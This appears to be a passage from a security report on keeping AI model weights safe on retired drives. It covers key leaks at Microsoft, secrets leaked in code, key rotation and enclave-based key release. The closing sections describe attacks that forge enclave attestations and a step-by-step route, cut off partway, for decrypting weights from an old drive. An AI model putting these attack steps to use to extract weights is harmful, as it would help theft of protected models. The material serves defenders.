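AWS uses this approach for instance storage, the temporary local storage on its rented servers. On servers with NVMe drives, a type of fast SSD, a hardware module encrypts everything with AES-256, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*. The module generates a separate key for each customer and volume and never releases it. When the customer stops or terminates the server, AWS destroys the key and cannot recover it. Customers can't turn the encryption off.

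Because the module encrypts data on its way to the drive, it should also protect swap files, crash dumps and direct transfers from a GPU, provided they go to instance storage. It doesn't use the server's main processor, so it should not slow training.

Customers have to trust AWS, though. They cannot supply their own key for this storage, as AWS's *Key Management* confirms for SageMaker, and they cannot check that the module has destroyed the old key. AWS also sanitizes its drives before they leave its control, so someone could obtain a readable drive only if both the key destruction and the sanitization had failed.

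Some AWS servers lack this hardware, and some older types with hard drives use one-time keys instead. AWS's *How to Protect Data at Rest with Amazon EC2 Instance Store Encryption* is meant to help customers protect data themselves on server types without built-in encryption.

#### What a throwaway key leaves out

A throwaway key protects only the volume that uses it. On a typical server, the operating system is on a different drive or volume that has to survive a restart, and crash dumps, logs and swap often go there by default. In HyperPod, AWS encrypts this system volume with an AWS-owned key unless the customer provides one (AWS, 2026). That key still exists after the server stops. Customers can also attach a second persistent volume and choose a key for it.

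An operator that runs its own servers can instead put swap, crash dumps, container files and download caches on the scratch volume, where they all become unreadable when the server shuts down. Engineers who need a crash dump can copy it to encrypted shared storage before then. Google's practice of putting container files and logs on the local SSD has a similar advantage if that drive uses a throwaway key.

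The throwaway key can also end up on a drive. It is in the operating system's memory while the server runs, so a crash dump may include it. If the dump is written to the system drive, and that drive is later sold with the encrypted one, a buyer could use the key from the first to read the second. Hibernation causes the same problem because it saves the contents of memory to a drive before turning the power off. Servers rarely need to hibernate, so operators can disable it. AWS's design avoids both problems because the key never enters the server's memory.

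The method also doesn't protect plaintext already on a drive, which was the problem with Morgan Stanley's servers, so a used drive needs sanitizing first.

### What each drive may hold

Whether a drive can leave depends mainly on how the cluster uses it. An operator should therefore record each drive's uses and when encryption began, and update the record if the drive moves to another server. If the operator cannot confirm the conditions in the last column of the table below, it has to sanitize or destroy the drive.

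| Drive | What it may hold | What must be true before it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| System drive of any server | Swap, crash dumps, logs, container images, scripts with passwords or access tokens | The operator encrypted the whole drive from its first use, with a key that is not on it, and has revoked any credentials it held |
| Scratch SSD of a training server | Parts of checkpoints, staging files, weights and optimizer data that did not fit in memory | It used throwaway keys from its first use, and no crash dump elsewhere contains one |
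| Cache SSD of an inference server | Complete models, often in their smallest form | It used throwaway keys from its first use, or it held only models that the developer encrypted before upload and nothing wrote a decrypted copy |
| SSD in a shared file system | Pieces of recent checkpoints, exported models and evaluation copies | Every folder with weights was encrypted from the start, including temporary and personal folders, and the keys are stored elsewhere |
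| Hard drive in a shared file system | Pieces of checkpoints from many old training runs | As for the SSDs, and the old keys are still secret or the operator has destroyed every copy |
| Drive in a cloud provider's object store | Pieces of many customers' files | The provider has followed its own disposal procedure; the customer's protection is encryption before upload, with a key the provider does not have |
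| Researcher's workstation or laptop drive | Exported and compressed models, download caches, saved credentials | The whole drive was encrypted from its first use, its passphrase is too strong to guess, and the operator has revoked the credentials |
| Backup drive or tape | Copies from any of the above, including files since deleted | The backup software encrypted everything before writing it, and the key is not in the same set of backups |

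## Two Microsoft incidents: how keys leak and what follows for drives already gone

An operator can inspect a drive before selling it, but must keep the keys secret for as long as anyone has the drive. Even companies with large security teams lose control of keys. Microsoft disclosed two such cases in 2023: hackers had used one of its signing keys to read US officials' email, and its own AI researchers had published a link to private files that included passwords and keys. Neither case is known to have exposed secret model weights, but the keys to weights can leak in the same ways.

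### The signing key behind the Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, linked the group to the Chinese government.

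When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token and signs it with a private key, so that other services can check where the token came from. The hacking group Storm-0558 had one of these keys, which Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to sign its own tokens, so it did not need passwords. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens, the hackers could open business and government mailboxes too.

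Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced its consumer signing keys by hand and stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. No system warned staff that old keys were still active, so the seven-year-old key still worked in 2023. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did because it had paid for extra logs and written its own alert.

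In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this explanation of the theft:

1. In April 2021, the system that signs tokens crashed and saved a crash dump.
2. Microsoft's software should have removed the key from the dump, but a fault that depended on the timing of events left it there.
3. A security scan missed the key, and the dump was moved to a debugging system on the company's internet-connected network.
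4. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system.

Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable route. In March 2024 it added a correction to the same page, saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key and that the timing fault had affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left that environment by mistake and that the hackers had found it in a debugging system.

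The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when it had lost the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and an adversary with a quantum computer. In November 2023, Microsoft told the Board that its published explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the explanation until four months later, after repeated questions.

The crash-dump story is therefore plausible but unproven. Crash dumps can contain keys, and Microsoft acknowledged that its rules had not prohibited staff from moving dumps out of the secure environment. If an operator that sells drives doesn't know when a key leaked, it cannot tell which drives left before the theft and has to treat all of them as exposed.

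A stolen signing key could also open encrypted weights. Many key management services decide whether to unwrap a data key by checking a token from an identity system. An attacker who had copied wrapped keys from a used drive could forge such a token, pose as the training program, and ask the service to unwrap them. An HSM would not stop this, because the request would look legitimate. The Board noted that Storm-0558 could have used its key on other cloud applications that trusted it.

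### The link that exposed 38 TB

The other leak began when Microsoft's AI researchers published open image-recognition models and told readers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to download them through a link to Microsoft's Azure storage. The link included a shared access signature (SAS) token, which specifies what its holder may open and until when.

According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token opened the whole storage account, which contained 38 TB of private data besides the models. The data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could also change or delete files. An attacker could have hidden malicious code in the model files, and it would have run on the computers of people who loaded them.

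The researchers first published the token in July 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. On October 6, 2021, they extended it to October 2051. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the problem on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later, after the account had been open for nearly three years.

Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the link exposed the backups and messages, though it did not mention passwords or keys. Microsoft found no risk to customers. One of its scanners had already detected the link, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the result as a false alarm.

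Azure's standard encryption of stored data did not protect the files, because the service decrypts them for anyone with a valid token. If the employees' backup software had encrypted the files before uploading them, with a key stored elsewhere, anyone who followed the link would have downloaded only ciphertext.

This type of token is also hard to track. The user's computer creates it by signing it with the storage account's key, so Azure has no record of it. Wiz explained that canceling one token requires replacing the account key, which also breaks every other link signed with the old key. Microsoft now recommends that SAS links last an hour or less.

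### How keys to weights end up in files

A program that saves encrypted checkpoints needs either a key or a credential for the key service each time it starts. The safest approach is to issue it a temporary credential. It is easier to put a permanent one in a file, and copies of that file can then spread through the training pipeline:

- A researcher puts the key in a configuration file so that a training job can restart overnight. The file goes into the project's code repository, and everyone who downloads the code gets the key.
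- An engineer moves the key to an environment variable to keep it out of the code. When the job fails, a debugging tool prints all its environment variables in a log.
- A researcher prints the key in a notebook, a document that stores code together with its results, to check that it loaded correctly. The notebook saves the key with the other results, and backup software copies it.
- A developer builds the key into a container image. Every server that runs the image may then have the key on its drive.

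*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found several of these mistakes in public AI applications. The study examined 972,546 applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three platforms for sharing AI models. It found 3,418 different secrets written into the code or container images of 4,846 applications, about 0.5% of those examined. The most common type was the RSA private key, with 662 cases. One official Replicate application had a Hugging Face access token in its container image, and the same token appeared in the images of 76 others.

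Following a platform's advice did not always prevent leaks. Hugging Face tells developers to store secrets in its settings and pass them to the program as environment variables. Gu and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese security company QI-ANXIN, flagged 936 applications that did this but might print the secrets in public logs. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 176 in total, a small share of the 132,853 Hugging Face applications that used such secrets. Many of the applications probably came from hobbyists, so these rates may not apply to large AI developers.

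For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz searched GitHub for secrets from the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list of private AI firms, leaving out the few that did not use the site. It found verified leaks from 65% of them, in places that included Python code, notebooks and configuration files. One Hugging Face token, in a deleted copy of a code repository, gave access to about 1,000 private models, so someone with that token could have reached them without buying a used drive.

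Wiz sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from a high figure. SecureWorld reported the result as *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025), but it is less surprising than it sounds. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a finding by GitGuardian, which also sells such tools, that 4.61% of 69.6 million public repositories contained at least one secret. At that rate, a company with 22 repositories would have about a 65% chance of at least one leak, if leaks were independent. Wiz also searched employees' personal repositories. Its figure counts companies with at least one leaked secret, and many of those leaks would not have exposed any weights.

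The problem appears to be growing. In its latest annual report, published in March, GitGuardian (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, up 34% from the year before. About 1.28 million of them were for AI services, up 81%. Public code grew by 43%, faster than the total number of new secrets, so part of the increase reflects more programming.

Keeping secrets in a dedicated store reduces these leaks, but the store itself can be breached. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets its users had stored for their applications, and advised the affected users to replace them.

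### Credentials on a server's boot drive

A server's boot drive, which holds the operating system, settings and logs, can expose encrypted weights if it also contains a working credential for the key service. Someone who buys it together with a data drive can log in as the old server, get the service to unwrap the data keys and decrypt the weights. An operator that has encrypted the weights carefully may still treat the boot drive as harmless.

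The attack works only if the buyer can reach the key service over the internet and the credential still has permission to use the key encryption key. An operator can block the attack by configuring the key service to accept requests only from the operator's own network. The operator can also set an alarm for requests involving data keys from retired drives, since no legitimate program should need them.

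Old credentials often still work. GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026. Those secrets were on public GitHub, so their owners had more reason to revoke them than they would have for secrets on a drive in a warehouse.

The company also analyzed secrets that malware had stolen from 6,943 computers and found 33,185 different ones, or about five per computer. About 59% of the machines were servers that automatically build and test software, and the rest were mostly developers' workstations. Some of the secrets may have existed only in memory, and training servers may hold fewer, but an operator would be unwise to assume that a boot drive contains none.

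How long the danger lasts depends on how the server proves its identity.

| How the server proves its identity | What may be on the boot drive | What a buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent password or access key | The credential itself | Use it until the operator revokes it |
| Private key with a certificate | Both, in ordinary files | Use them until the certificate expires or the operator revokes it |
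| Temporary token, renewed automatically | Usually an expired token | Nothing, unless the drive also holds what renews the token |
| Private key inside a security chip on the motherboard | No usable key | Nothing with the drive alone, but the whole server may still be able to log in |

Temporary tokens work well here because a drive takes longer than an hour to reach a buyer. But a server on the operator's own premises still needs a way to get its first token, often a permanent secret in a file. A security chip avoids the file, but operators often sell complete servers with the chip still inside. They should therefore revoke a server's identity when they retire it, whichever method it uses.

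If an operator discovers that it sold a boot drive with a working password, it can still cancel the password and check the key service's logs for unexpected requests. If the logs are complete and show none, the data drive is safe again.

### Why a leaked encryption key is harder to deal with

Microsoft stopped Storm-0558 from using the stolen signing key by invalidating it, so that services refused any token signed with it. This works because a forged token is useful only if a service accepts it. But someone with an encrypted drive and its encryption key doesn't need anyone's permission. They can decrypt the drive on a computer with no network connection, so the owner's logs wouldn't record it.

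An owner that still has the data can respond to a leaked key by encrypting the data again. *The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (2016) describes two ways to do this. Active revocation re-encrypts stored files immediately, while lazy revocation waits until someone next changes the file. Both require access to the storage. For example, AWS says that to change the key for a file in Amazon's S3 service, the owner has to read the file and write it again. An owner cannot do that to a drive it has sold. Morgan Stanley tried to recover its drives, and most were still missing years later.

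Replacing only the key encryption key, known as key rotation, does not help either, because the retired drive still holds its old wrapped data keys and the old key still opens them. Key services normally keep the old key too, because the owner's other old files need it. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* confirms that old key versions stay active to unwrap old data keys. Amazon's service keeps every version until the customer deletes the whole key. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* also warns that rotation does not replace data keys or reduce the damage from a leaked data key.

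AWS recommends rotating keys only when a regulation or contract requires it, because its service keeps all the old key versions and rotation therefore adds no security. Google Cloud instead recommends regular, automatic rotation, because it limits how much data one stolen version can decrypt.

Their advice fits different kinds of leak. If an attacker steals a credential that grants use of the key, rotation doesn't help, because the service automatically picks the right key version for each file. AWS has designed its service to make theft of the key very unlikely, which leaves stolen credentials as the main risk. If an attacker gets a copy of one key version, for instance from a backup or a crash dump, rotation limits the damage as Google describes. A developer whose software loads the key encryption key into a server's memory, as CryptoTensors does, has more reason to follow Google's advice.

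The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers rotate keys often, for example monthly. Rotation clearly helps with signing keys, because services can stop accepting the old key soon after it is replaced. But an encryption key has to stay available for as long as anyone needs the data it protects.

The Board also advised providers to keep logs of access to important keys for at least two years after the keys expire. This may be too short for an encryption key, since a buyer can wait longer before trying to use a drive.

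### One key for the fleet or many

A leaked key exposes every retired drive that relies on it. Suppose an operator retires 10,000 drives evenly over five years, or 500 each quarter. If it uses one key encryption key for all of them and that key leaks at the end of the five years, the leak exposes all 10,000 drives. If it uses a different key encryption key for each quarter's drives, one leaked key exposes about 500.

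| Key encryption key | Keys over five years | Retired drives exposed by one leaked key |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole fleet | 1 | 10,000 |
| One per year | 5 | 2,000 |
| One per quarter | 20 | 500 |
| One per month | 60 | About 167 |
| One per drive | 10,000 | 1 |

The number of drives exposed also depends on when the operator discovers the leak. If it discovers after three years that the fleet-wide key has leaked, 6,000 drives will already have left. It can still protect the other 4,000 by re-encrypting their contents elsewhere and sanitizing the drives before they leave. If it doesn't notice until the end of the fifth year, those 4,000 will have left too. Microsoft needed a customer's help to discover that an attacker had its signing key.

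The figures in the table assume that each drive holds data wrapped under only one key. But a drive may stay in use for five years and collect files from 20 quarters. A leaked quarterly key could then affect almost every drive in use during that quarter, though it would open only the files written in those three months. To limit the number of drives affected, the operator can also encrypt each drive's volume with its own key.

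Having more keys does not by itself reduce the average damage. If a single fleet-wide key has a 2% chance of leaking, the operator exposes 200 drives on average. If each of 20 quarterly keys also has a 2% chance, the average is still 200 drives, and the chance of at least one leak rises to about 33%. Separate keys prevent one leak from exposing every drive, but they reduce the average only if each key is less likely to leak than the single key.

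Quarterly keys can limit what an intrusion exposes if the operator takes each key out of everyday use when its quarter ends. Fewer servers then handle the key, and fewer people have permission to use it. The operator can also destroy the key once nobody needs the data it encrypts. But if all 20 keys are in one database, or one credential can use them all, a single intrusion may still expose everything.

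#### Separating keys by training run

The number of exposed drives can be a poor measure of harm when the drives hold model weights, because one drive may hold a complete model. Losing 500 drives with the company's best model could do more harm than losing 9,500 with abandoned experiments. If each training run has its own key, a leaked key exposes only that run's files, whichever drives they are on.

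It also gives the operator a natural point at which to destroy the key. When a run ends, the developer can copy the few checkpoints it wants to keep, encrypt them with new data keys and a new key encryption key, and destroy every copy of the old key encryption key. Rewrapping the existing data keys would not be enough, because a data key that leaked during training would still decrypt the checkpoint.

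A long run may last several quarters, so a developer can combine the two methods and change the key every quarter within each run. With 50 runs a year and four keys for each, it would have 1,000 keys after five years, which software can easily track. On AWS, each should be a separate key with its own permissions, because automatic rotation would keep all the versions under a single key and the developer could not destroy an old version without destroying the rest. Google lets customers destroy individual versions, but they must first check that no data still depends on them.

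The developer also needs a record of which keys protected the files on each drive. Without this record, the developer cannot tell after a leak which weights are at risk, or whether destroying an old key would still protect anything.

### What a future quantum computer could unwrap

Someone who keeps an encrypted drive for decades may eventually be able to attack it with a quantum computer. Cryptographers expect AES-256 to withstand this. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces the search for a 256-bit key from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still far too many to carry out.

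RSA and elliptic-curve encryption are much more vulnerable to quantum computers. Both use a public key to encrypt and a related private key to decrypt. An RSA public key contains a large number, N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Ordinary computers would take far too long to find them when N has 2,048 bits, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm. The same algorithm would break elliptic-curve encryption. No publicly known quantum computer is close to the size and reliability this needs.

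If a developer encrypts a checkpoint with AES-256 but wraps its data key with RSA, an attacker who can calculate the private key from the public key can unwrap the data key and decrypt the checkpoint without breaking AES. Operators rarely keep public keys secret, and a server's boot drive may well contain one. Breaking a single RSA key would expose every file whose data key it wraps, just as leaking the private key would.

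Destroying every copy of the RSA private key would not help in this case, because the attacker can calculate it from the public key.

Some developers may choose public-key wrapping for the protection it offers today. A training server that has only the public key can save checkpoints but cannot unwrap the data keys of old ones, so someone who steals the server's files gets no key that opens earlier checkpoints. However, the server needs help from another system, which holds the private key, to resume after a crash.

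A developer can keep this advantage by using a post-quantum method, which relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. NIST approved one for exchanging keys, ML-KEM, in 2024. Because these methods are newer, a cautious developer can combine one with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker must break both. The simpler choice is to wrap data keys with AES-256 in a key management service, as Google does in its own storage systems.

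How much this matters depends on how long the weights stay valuable. A model from 2026 may have little commercial value by the time anyone can break RSA, because better models may be freely available. But models can memorize medical records or trade secrets in their training data, and these may stay sensitive for decades.

Changing the wrapping method protects only drives the developer still has, and on an SSD the old RSA-wrapped key may survive in stale pages even after the developer replaces it. If the data has to stay secret for that long, drives that have held RSA-wrapped keys therefore need sanitizing before release.

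## Keys released only to enclaves: the Weight Custody Manifest and the TEE.fail attack

A key service that accepts a password will unwrap data keys for anyone who has the password, including a stranger who found it on an old boot drive. A stricter service releases keys only to an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The processor signs an attestation, a report of the software running in the enclave, and the service checks it before releasing a key. A stolen password alone is then not enough to decrypt a used drive. But researchers have shown that someone with a server and cheap equipment can forge attestations, so a thief might still get the key years after the drive left its owner's possession.

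### How a key reaches an enclave

Most enclaves for AI are complete virtual machines. Intel's technology for them is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects single programs. In all three, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the server's operating system never has. The protection can extend to recent NVIDIA GPUs, so the weights stay encrypted as they move between the processor and the GPU.

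In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing keys in this way. It is for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own servers. The developer delivers encrypted weights and sets the conditions for decrypting them, and a key broker enforces those conditions. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

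1. The program in the enclave asks the broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a transport key. The measurement is a hash, so any change to the software changes it. If the developer requires it, the GPU supplies a signed report too.
3. The broker checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, and makes sure that nobody has revoked them and that the report is fresh.
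4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker seals the decryption key, meaning it encrypts the key so that only this enclave can open it. If anything differs, it sends no key.
5. The program opens the sealed key and decrypts the weights inside the enclave.

The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The key is sealed because it passes through the server's ordinary software, which the server's operator controls. The operator can copy the sealed key but cannot decrypt it.

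*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a similar exchange. For envelope encryption, the enclave sends the wrapped data key along with its attestation report. The key service unwraps the data key and encrypts it for the enclave. An attacker who deceives the service once therefore gets only one data key, whereas a CryptoTensors broker would give the attacker the master key.

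Because the measurement identifies one exact version of the software, the developer has to approve every update. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise run an old version with a known flaw, obtain the key through the normal release process, and use the flaw to reach the weights.

A matching measurement shows only that the approved software is running. Someone still has to make sure it doesn't leak the weights or write them to a drive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to read the source code, build the program independently, and compare the results.

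### What OPAQUE tested

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel enclave servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this kind of comparison, but it shows only that the published code produces the published software.

The public demonstration tests much less. As Pogorelec explains, the broker and the protected program both run in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. The software passes all 91 checks in the accompanying test suite, which has four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10 checks). The suite uses made-up manufacturer certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on the GPU. Passing it shows that the broker's logic accepts and rejects the right reports, but a developer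 still has to test whether the server it plans to use isolates the weights.

The standard is also a preview from one company. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, wrote in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that an open format needs independent implementations.

The developer can later withdraw access so that the broker stops releasing the key, but anyone who has already extracted the key from an enclave still has it.

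### Who holds the key and who must be trusted

Attestation shifts trust from the people who run the server to those who decide which attestation reports to accept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its 2026 reference architecture for running models in enclaves, describes a fourth arrangement.

| Where the key is | Who could release it wrongly | Main difficulty |
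|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the developer's account | The provider, or anyone who can change the account's access policy | The provider may also run the servers that the enclave is meant to guard against |
| A key service on the developer's own machine | The developer's administrators | The developer has to build it securely and check attestations correctly |
| A key service inside the enclave | Nobody, if the hardware and software work as designed | The key may disappear when the enclave stops |
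| A key-release authority, in NVIDIA's architecture | The authority's administrators | Everyone else depends on the authority enforcing the developer's policy |

The cloud provider's service is the most convenient because it may already be able to check enclaves. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way around the check. An intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, add themselves to the key's access policy, and request decryption without attacking an enclave.

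NVIDIA divides the work among more parties. The model's developer encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. The key-release authority keeps the list of approved measurements, runs the key service and records each release. The company operating the servers keeps them running but should never have the keys or the unencrypted weights. The supplier of the enclave software should not have the keys either, unless it explicitly runs the key service.

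This separation prevents a dishonest server operator from simply reading a model off a disk. NVIDIA says its architecture covers this threat but not several others, including a compromised key-release administrator and physical attacks.

For a drive that has already left, the administrator is the greater worry of the two, because an administrator needs no special equipment. They can add their own program to the approved list and have the key delivered to it. An intruder who steals the administrator's account five years later can do the same. It would help to require two people to approve each change, as Google does for its hardware security modules.

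Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for particularly dangerous models and connecting it only when someone needs to load the weights. This would suit old checkpoints, since their developer may need the key only a few times a year. A thief with a retired drive could not contact the service between those uses.

### What enclaves change for a retired drive

Enclaves reduce the number of places where plaintext and keys exist while the server is running, so fewer copies of them end up on drives. They don't strengthen the ciphertext itself, because a file encrypted with AES-256 is equally hard to decrypt whether an enclave or an ordinary program wrote it.

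| Possible spill | On an ordinary server | With an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Swap or crash dump made by the host's operating system | May contain weights and keys | Contains only ciphertext from the enclave's memory |
| Debugging dump of GPU memory | May contain the server's part of the model | The GPU blocks it, unless someone has enabled debug mode |
| Swap, crash dumps and temporary files made inside the enclave | Not applicable | Plaintext, unless the enclave encrypts its own disk |
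| Password for the key service on the boot drive | Often present | Unnecessary if the broker relies on attestation |
| Copies made before the weights entered the enclave | Plaintext, unless the developer encrypted them | The same |

Temporary files inside the enclave are easy to overlook. An enclave that runs as a virtual machine has its own operating system, which can write swap and crash dumps to a virtual disk. Memory encryption does not cover that disk, which is usually a file or volume on an ordinary drive. The enclave can encrypt its temporary disk with a throwaway key, like those used for scratch storage. The host never has this key, so the host's crash dumps cannot contain it.

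Releasing keys only to enclaves most clearly benefits the boot drive. The enclave program is normally not secret, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn developers not to put secrets in it, because anyone could extract them. A buyer who finds the program on a drive therefore learns how it works but gets no key. To use the program, the buyer would need a processor that the broker still accepts.

An operator that sells the complete server also sells that processor. The buyer can start the approved program on it and request the key. If the broker still accepts the machine, it will release the key to an enclave on hardware that the buyer can open and modify. The operator should therefore remove a server from the broker's list before selling it, even if the drives have been sanitized, because the buyer may have obtained encrypted drives elsewhere.

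Enclaves also don't protect copies made before the weights were encrypted. Training usually leaves unencrypted weights in the developer's own storage, and the developer then encrypts them for the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copy immediately, but the drives that held it still need sanitizing. The alternative is to train the model inside enclaves.

### Inference, training and the cost of encryption

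Running a finished model in an enclave is now practical. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead on a server with an Intel Xeon 6 processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran the same work on the same disks and GPUs with protection on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in the subject, but they also report the cases in which the overhead was high.

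| Work | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| Inference on one GPU, modified software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

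The calculations ran about as fast as before. The extra time came from encrypting the messages between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs. Modified software sends fewer messages between the processor and a GPU, which explains the large improvement on a single GPU. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and software cannot avoid most of that traffic.

Saving checkpoints should not add much overhead. Each GPU exchanged encrypted data with the processor at about 10 GB per second, so in the earlier example of 1,000 servers saving a 14 TB checkpoint, each GPU would take about 0.2 seconds to send its 1.75 GB.

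Pinned memory normally provides an accidental safeguard by keeping PyTorch's checkpoint copies out of swap, but Asad and Grunseid found that enclaves on their system did not support it. A developer should therefore turn off swap inside the enclave.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of servers, and these tests covered only one. In large clusters, network cards usually use GPUDirect RDMA to read GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown, which could be considerable. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to let network cards and GPUs communicate directly inside the protected area, but their system did not yet have the hardware and drivers for it.

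The direct path from a GPU to an SSD probably fails in protected mode for the same reason. Losing that path would slow some storage systems but also close one route by which plaintext reaches a drive.

The main reason to train in enclaves is to protect weights from intruders and dishonest staff, who can steal them from a running server. Enclaves also make drives safer to sell, but few developers would use them for that alone. If a training run costs $200 million in computing time, a slowdown of 10–13% adds $20–26 million, roughly the August price of a thousand 30 TB SSDs.

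### TEE.fail and related attacks

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves, which are also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing between them. They used second-hand parts and ordinary soldering tools, and the equipment cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*).

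The attack works because the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This lets an observer recognize repeated values without breaking the cipher. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory. The server version supports up to 1 TB.

The results covered all three companies' protections:

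- **Intel.** From a fully updated machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key behind Intel's attestations for both SGX and TDX. They could then sign a report for any software, running on any processor, with no enclave at all.
- **AMD.** They extracted signing keys from a program running in an enclave on a Zen 5 server processor, despite a newer AMD feature meant to hide the encrypted memory from the host.
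- **NVIDIA.** They did not break the GPU's own protection. Instead, they presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and passed the check while running AI workloads without protection.

Two related attacks on older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before. According to Keysight (2025), the equipment for them cost between $50 and $1,000, and WireTap extracted an attestation signing key from Intel's SGX. With Battering RAM, an insider could defeat attestation and add hidden code to protected programs. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop the attack, warned that data center maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace.

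In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that actively interferes with DDR5 memory. A device built from $159 of parts makes some memory writes silently fail, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and it passed attestation. They could also read another customer's protected memory, but they showed this only in TDX's default mode, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes. TDX's stronger optional mode did not prevent the forged measurement. The attack also affects AMD's SEV-SNP.

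These attacks all require someone to open the server, though installing the DDRop device takes only minutes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so a broker can't prevent this by requiring the latest update.

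#### The manufacturers' replies

Intel responded to TEE.fail by confirming that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope for its enclaves' protections. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the research covers the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, the family that Asad and Grunseid used for their speed tests. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm had earlier taken the same position on Battering RAM.

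Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and they expect attacks like TEE.fail to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a developer that runs enclaves in its own guarded data center, where outsiders can't easily open the servers and the enclave still protects against malicious software. That position is much less reassuring for the Weight Custody Manifest. Siddique told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer", but the customer has the servers on its own premises and can open them at any time. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved them.

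### From a forged attestation to an old drive

Someone with a retired drive and a stolen attestation key may be able to decrypt the weights without going near the developer's data center:

1. The attacker copies the ciphertext and the wrapped data key from the drive. The approved program may be on the same drive, in which case they can calculate its measurement.
2. They ask the broker for a challenge and sign a false report saying that the approved program is running in an enclave. They include a transport key of their own.
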